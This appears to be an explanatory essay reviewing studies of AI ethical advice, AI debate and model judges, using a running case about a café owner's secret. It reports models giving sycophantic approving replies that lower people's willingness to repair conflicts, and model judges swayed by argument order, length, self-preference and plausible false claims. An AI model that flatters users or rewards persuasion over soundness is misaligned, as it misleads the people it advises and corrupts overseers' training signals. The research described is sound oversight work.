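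In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ethical advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and about equally nuanced. In a separate experiment, GPT's explanations of moral judgments also scored slightly higher than ordinary people's. Scientific American reported the team's view that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. It also reported a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to treat such results skeptically.

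A rating for correctness is still an opinion. If you believe that a promise binds you whatever happens, you will probably rate advice to keep Martin's secret as more correct than advice to break it. Averaging 900 people's ratings shows which advice is more popular, but it would show which is better only if people could reliably recognise good advice, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. High ratings are still some evidence of quality, because readers can notice when an answer ignores an obvious consideration or contradicts itself, though they are less likely to notice a relevant point that neither answer mentions.

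One answer to this worry is to ask people with more training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from the same column. Their raters were ordinary people, business students, and a small panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics. To reduce the effect of style, the researchers gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to copy. They used only columns published after GPT-4's release, whereas some of Dillion and colleagues' dilemmas may have been in GPT-4o's training data, possibly with Appiah's answers.

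When raters saw one piece of advice at a time, they found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but so few of them took part that this could easily be chance. The experts' result makes it less likely that GPT-4 had merely impressed people who knew nothing about ethics. However, Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and people can find clear advice useful even when it tells them to do the wrong thing.

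In the second experiment, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of choices favoured a human adviser before people had read any advice. This fell to 53.2 per cent when people read both answers knowing who had written them, and to 46.3 per cent when they read them without knowing. People's distrust of AI moral advice therefore seems to weaken once they read some. Whether this is desirable depends on the quality of the advice, which the experiment didn't measure independently.

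There is some evidence that models give eloquent advice for poor reasons. PsyPost reported a study by Maier and colleagues in which models favoured inaction even more strongly than people do. The models also systematically favoured either "yes" or "no" as an answer, which people didn't. A model that leans towards "no" would advise you to keep quiet if you asked whether you should tell Ruth, but to tell her if you asked whether you should keep quiet. Readers might still rate each answer highly, because each reader sees only one.

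### Advice that takes your side

Readers may also like advice because it approves of what they did. The ELEPHANT tests measure how often models give such approval. Later, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two studies, people imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the approving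 replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

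The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters, compared with 50 per cent for those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system made a significant difference to either rating in the table. However, people trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it.

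Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain the result. If Martin asks a model whether he was wrong to demand your silence, and it replies that he was only protecting his business, the reply leaves Ruth out. He may then feel less need to tell her himself, though that would have been the easiest way out of your dilemma.

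People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to consult the same adviser again. They also had more trust in the approving model, including in its moral integrity, and often described it as fair or objective. If a developer used such ratings as the reward, training would favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

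The experiments have no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in willingness to apologise could therefore come from approval making people more stubborn, criticism making them more conciliatory, or both. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem only if the forum's verdicts were fair. The ratings record people's intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether they later made peace.

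### Changed minds and better judgments

None of these studies used a model that had learned from moral debates. Wen and colleagues trained models on approval of their answers to programming problems and questions about stories, Hackenburg and colleagues optimised models for political persuasion, and the studies of moral advice mostly used ordinary chatbots. A model trained to answer moral objections might affect people differently.

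They could test this with cases in which one extra fact would settle the matter for almost everyone. Suppose Martin has already shown Ruth the accounts, but you don't know it. One group of people would read the full story and give their verdicts. If nearly all of them agreed that you had no reason to break your promise, that verdict would be the standard. A second group would read the story without the extra fact and then talk to a model that knew it. The model would argue for the standard verdict to half of them and against it to the rest.

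Suppose that before debate training, the model moves 40 per cent of people towards the standard verdict when it argues for it, and 25 per cent away when it argues against it. If these figures rise to 55 and 40 per cent after training, the model has become more persuasive, but its advantage when arguing for the better-informed verdict is still 15 points. If they change to 55 and 20 per cent, the advantage grows to 35 points, and the model's success at persuading people becomes a better guide to what they would think if they knew all the facts.

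## Experiments on whether judges can tell sound arguments from persuasive ones

Debate is a useful training signal only if the judge tends to side with the sounder argument. Researchers can measure how often this happens on questions of fact.

### People judging unfamiliar science

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, each pair containing one true statement and one false one. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into them and then concluded that they weren't viable.

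Before reading any arguments, each person said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, which of the two statements they thought was true, and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and the person chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which could be true or false, and the person could ask it questions.

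The study includes 507 human judgments from five experiments, but its main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who talked to a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong, ended right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right, ended wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

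The consultant changed many people's minds, but about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Debate corrected about a third of the people who were wrong and misled about a tenth of those who were right. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, although it didn't make them more accurate.

Random guessing probably doesn't explain the debate group's improvement, even though the group happened to start below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. If people had simply guessed again and landed closer to 50, about 13 of the 38 who started with the right answer should have lost it, and only four did. The result still calls for caution because the two groups' final scores differ by just nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. After the debate, more than four in ten people still chose the false statement.

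Prior beliefs mattered a lot. Among people who were wrong about the general topic, such as those who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed, the share with the right answer rose from 20 to 44 per cent. Among the others, it rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. Of these, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, which is promising but could be due to chance.

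### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a more divisive subject than mirror life. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Most judges assessed several claims, which gave 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

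Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. People with mainstream views benefited most from having two sides. They were right 71.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 55.9 per cent after a consultancy. For sceptics the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could be chance. (The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2 for it, although a caption calls it significant.)

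The mainstream group did badly with consultants partly because its members abandoned correct answers. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Perhaps people who generally trust experts also trust a chatbot that cites papers.

The study is weak evidence that debate can overcome a strong false belief. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right about the specific claims 62.0 per cent of the time, and people with mainstream views were right 64.2 per cent of the time. The sceptics' general outlook had hardly made them less accurate, so debate had little extra error to correct.

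### The same debates with model judges

RLAIF uses a model as the judge, and the results for model judges are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their science debates. GPT-5.2 was more accurate with debate than without it, rising from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, just short of statistical significance, and fell by a similar amount with a consultant. Accuracy didn't change significantly for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

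Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so a debate could add little and could still lead the models to abandon a right answer. The researchers also instructed the models to hold a false general belief, to make them more like the mistaken people. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions were both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough.

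Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy was 78.5 per cent when it was given the persona of one of the human participants, including their age, politics and views on vaccines, and the debaters were told about this persona. It isn't clear why adopting a persona should make a model more accurate.

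### Votes and juries

A developer who distrusts a single judge could use several. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the person's confidence. If two people choose the false statement with confidences of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the true one with a confidence of 95, the group chooses the true statement by 95 to 85.

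Ordinary majorities were right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighted votes were right in 45.8 per cent before and 65.3 per cent after, the highest score of any method the researchers tried with people. Weighting added little, since after the debate weighted votes were right in 47 groups and ordinary majorities in 45. Chat-room discussion after the debate made no difference.

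Weighted voting didn't reliably improve models' accuracy. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent, which could be chance, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing the copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A copy abandoned its answer 26 per cent of the time when it alone was right, but only 18 per cent of the time when it alone was wrong.

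This pattern reversed in panels of different models, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Still, a developer who wants a panel of judges should probably not fill it with copies of one model.

### Checking the critic's claims

In these studies, debate may help people mainly by telling them things they didn't know. Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate was not consistently better than letting a model judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

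Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps such a judge. They tested five pairs of models, each with a debater stronger than the judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

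In three of the five pairs, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mostly because judges got better at spotting wrong solutions. This matters in training because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards whatever reasoning produced it. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so having an extra text to read doesn't fully explain the improvement.

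In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, the judge worked through that input itself. In a sample of correct debate verdicts, these judges had done their own checking at least 91 per cent of the time.

The judges in the other two pairs tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. In both pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Because the two conditions failed in the same two pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which matters more, and five pairs are too few to settle it.

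A single objection was also enough, since letting both sides reply left the verdict the same in 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the successful pairs. This result covers only the verdicts of untrained models, so replies could still be useful in training.

In the café case, a critic might object that Ruth could never recover her savings. A judge that summarises the objection would call it a serious concern and mark the advice down, while one that checks it would go back to the story to see whether anyone has guaranteed her investment.

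### Order, length and familiar style

Some things that sway model judges are unrelated to the arguments. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles about science and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When the judges had a clear preference, they chose the longer summary 74 per cent of the time. A longer summary may be more informative, so the researchers then held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. The longer one still won 57 per cent of the time, although the average difference between winner and loser was now about one word.

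With length controlled, order mattered more. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries changed the result in 24 per cent of pairs for the most stable judge and 53 per cent for the least stable. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could turn a preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. Letting judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion separately before deciding cut disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. The summaries were very similar, however, and order might matter less when the choice is clearer.

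*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested model judges in several languages, also found biases towards the first answer and the longer one. On average, judges favoured the first answer on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety. When people considered two answers equally good but the judge preferred one, it picked the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were small for most of the models tested but reached 23 percentage points for GPT-5-mini.

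Evidence is mixed on whether judges prefer their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge answers about images, found that they tended to score their own answers higher. Zarei and colleagues found no such preference overall. A model that writes well may deserve the high score it gives itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares rankings of the same text, so that a model is not counted as biased for ranking its own answer first when that answer is the best.

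Self-preference would be a particular problem in a tournament like the one De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran, where the policy judged eight of its own essays. Even with no rival model's essays to compare, it could favour the essays most typical of its own style, and training would then make that style more extreme.

### Judges in court cases that divided the court

The closest experiment to a moral debate comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed answer to score against. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

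Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge has to be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. To measure this, they assigned the advocates to sides at random, so that the merits of the cases should balance out. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p is 50/200, or 0.25. It should be close to 0 if the judge ignores the arguments, and it is 0.5 if the same advocate always wins. For the most uneven pair of advocates, p ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate won between 63 and 91 per cent of cases.

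The stronger advocates may have found better legal points or just written better. To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself and gave one version a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That version won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. The content of the arguments therefore affected who won, but this doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from content.

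A low p can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least persuadable judge, but reversing the order of the two sides changed its verdict 58 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 38 per cent for the other judges. When it read an argument for only one side, it switched to that side in 82 per cent of cases. It apparently couldn't tell which of two arguments was stronger, so neither advocate gained much advantage.

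Hearing two sides may also keep a judge from trying to please someone, because a debate judge has no single user to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, changed its verdict in 11 per cent of cases when it read an argument for the other side, but in 55 per cent when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier verdict.

### Errors and values

Carro and colleagues left value questions out of their study partly because researchers can't simply count a change of mind about values as a correction. In their study, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is mistaken, so a debate that changes their mind corrects an error. But suppose a judge of the café case believes that a promise binds you even if keeping it costs somebody else money. If a debate persuades this judge that you should tell Ruth, researchers can't simply assume that the judge was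 mistaken before.

The judge may still have made factual mistakes, such as thinking that Ruth could get her money back. Researchers could therefore question the judge separately about facts and values, before and after the debate. They might ask whether Ruth's loss would be permanent, and then how large a loss to a third party would have to be to justify breaking a promise. If the debate corrects the first answer without changing the second, the new verdict is based on better information. If only the second answer changes, the judge may have learned something about promises or may have been swayed by a good speaker.

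The first condition that Elasky and colleagues identified is also hard to test in ethics. If the critic and the judge disagree about how much promises matter, nobody can establish that the critic is better at recognising right answers.

Weighting votes by confidence is also risky on moral questions. In the science study, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after reading a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall, so it made sense to give their votes more weight. On a moral question, someone may be certain because they have thought hard about it or because they have never taken the other side seriously, and weighting by confidence would give both the same extra influence.

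### Six checks on a judge of the café case

Suppose a judge has read one argument for telling Ruth and one for keeping quiet, and has sided with telling her. Six simple changes to the test would help show what the verdict depended on. The changes work for human judges too, but different people should see each version, since a person will remember a version they have already read.

A first check is to have the same model write both arguments. If the judge sided with telling Ruth only because a stronger model had argued for it, the verdict may now change. Carro and colleagues used copies of one model for their science debates. In their 2025 debates on moral and opinion questions, they paired different models but had each model argue both sides when the debaters spoke simultaneously, which serves a similar purpose. Neither arrangement makes the contest completely fair, because a model may argue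 better for the side it favours, and keeping quiet may be easier to defend briefly than telling Ruth. The check also can't reveal a consideration that the model leaves out of both arguments.

Reversing the order of the options is the most widely used check, including on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asks models to choose the morally worse of two situations, presents each pair in both orders and describes this as standard practice. Suppose the judge favours telling Ruth in nine of ten runs when that argument comes first, but in only four of ten when it comes second. The verdict depends heavily on the order, but averaging the runs would hide this and give 65 per cent, which looks like a mild preference. Each order also needs several runs, because some judges change their verdicts even when the input is identical.

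If the debaters took turns, researchers can't swap the speeches, because the second speaker was answering the first. They have to hold the debate again with the other side opening. As with presentation flips, a judge that always preferred the longer argument would pass this test.

The third check, which is only a proposal for debate judges, is to have Martin tell the story, as in the later version of ELEPHANT: "I asked a friend to keep quiet while I tried to save my café. Now he wants to tell someone who is about to put her savings into it." The judge then reads the same two arguments, with only the names and pronouns changed to fit. If it now sides with silence, it probably favours whoever is speaking. The retelling has to keep every relevant fact, because otherwise a change of verdict could be reasonable. A judge that applied a fixed rule would still pass this check.

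Researchers could test whether a judge checks claims by planting a false one. They might state in the case that Ruth can't withdraw her money for five years, then add to the argument for silence a claim that she can withdraw it at any time. A careful judge should notice the contradiction and give the claim no weight. If the false claim makes silence win more often, the judge is accepting claims without checking them, like the judges in Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairs. This test is also a proposal, and it extends ELEPHANT's test of framing acceptance to debates.

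This check needs a control, because a judge that distrusted every claim would also pass. Another version of the argument could include a surprising claim that the evidence in the case shows to be true, for example that Martin has already missed three rent payments. The judge should accept this claim. Neither version tests how the judge handles a doubtful moral premise, such as that loyalty to an old friend comes before anything owed to a new one, because nothing in the case can contradict that premise.

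The fifth check, also a proposal in this form, is to have another model rewrite both arguments in the same plain style and at the same length. If the line about what sort of friend breaks a promise won votes because of its wording, its advantage should shrink. Zarei and colleagues did part of this by controlling length. Someone would have to confirm that the rewrites kept every reason, since omitting the permanence of Ruth's loss would unfairly weaken one side.

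Plain wording may protect judges less than you'd expect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 persuasion techniques on 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. Techniques that raters found more rhetorical didn't mislead the judges more. Persuasive explanations misled 11 of the 14 judges even on questions those judges could answer themselves. A calm, plausible and false account of how Martin's bank will rescue the café could therefore still win after being rewritten in plain words.

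Finally, researchers can test the judge on cases that nearly everyone decides the same way. Suppose Martin asks you to show Ruth forged accounts so that she'll invest, and offers you a share of her money. A strong model argues for helping him and a weaker one argues for refusing. If the judge sides with the strong model, skilled arguing can make it reject an obvious answer, and researchers shouldn't use it to score harder cases.

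MoralChoice's easy questions could supply such cases. Carro and colleagues used some of them in their 2025 debates but didn't measure how often the judge kept the accepted answer. A judge could also pass by recognising a familiar kind of wrongdoing and ignoring both arguments. Researchers could make this harder by changing one relevant fact, as Haas and colleagues suggest for tests of models. For example, if the accounts are genuine, Ruth has asked to see them and Martin has given permission, nearly everyone would say you may show them to her. A judge that still objects has probably reacted to the word "accounts". Passing both versions would still reveal little about how the judge weighs a promise against someone's savings.
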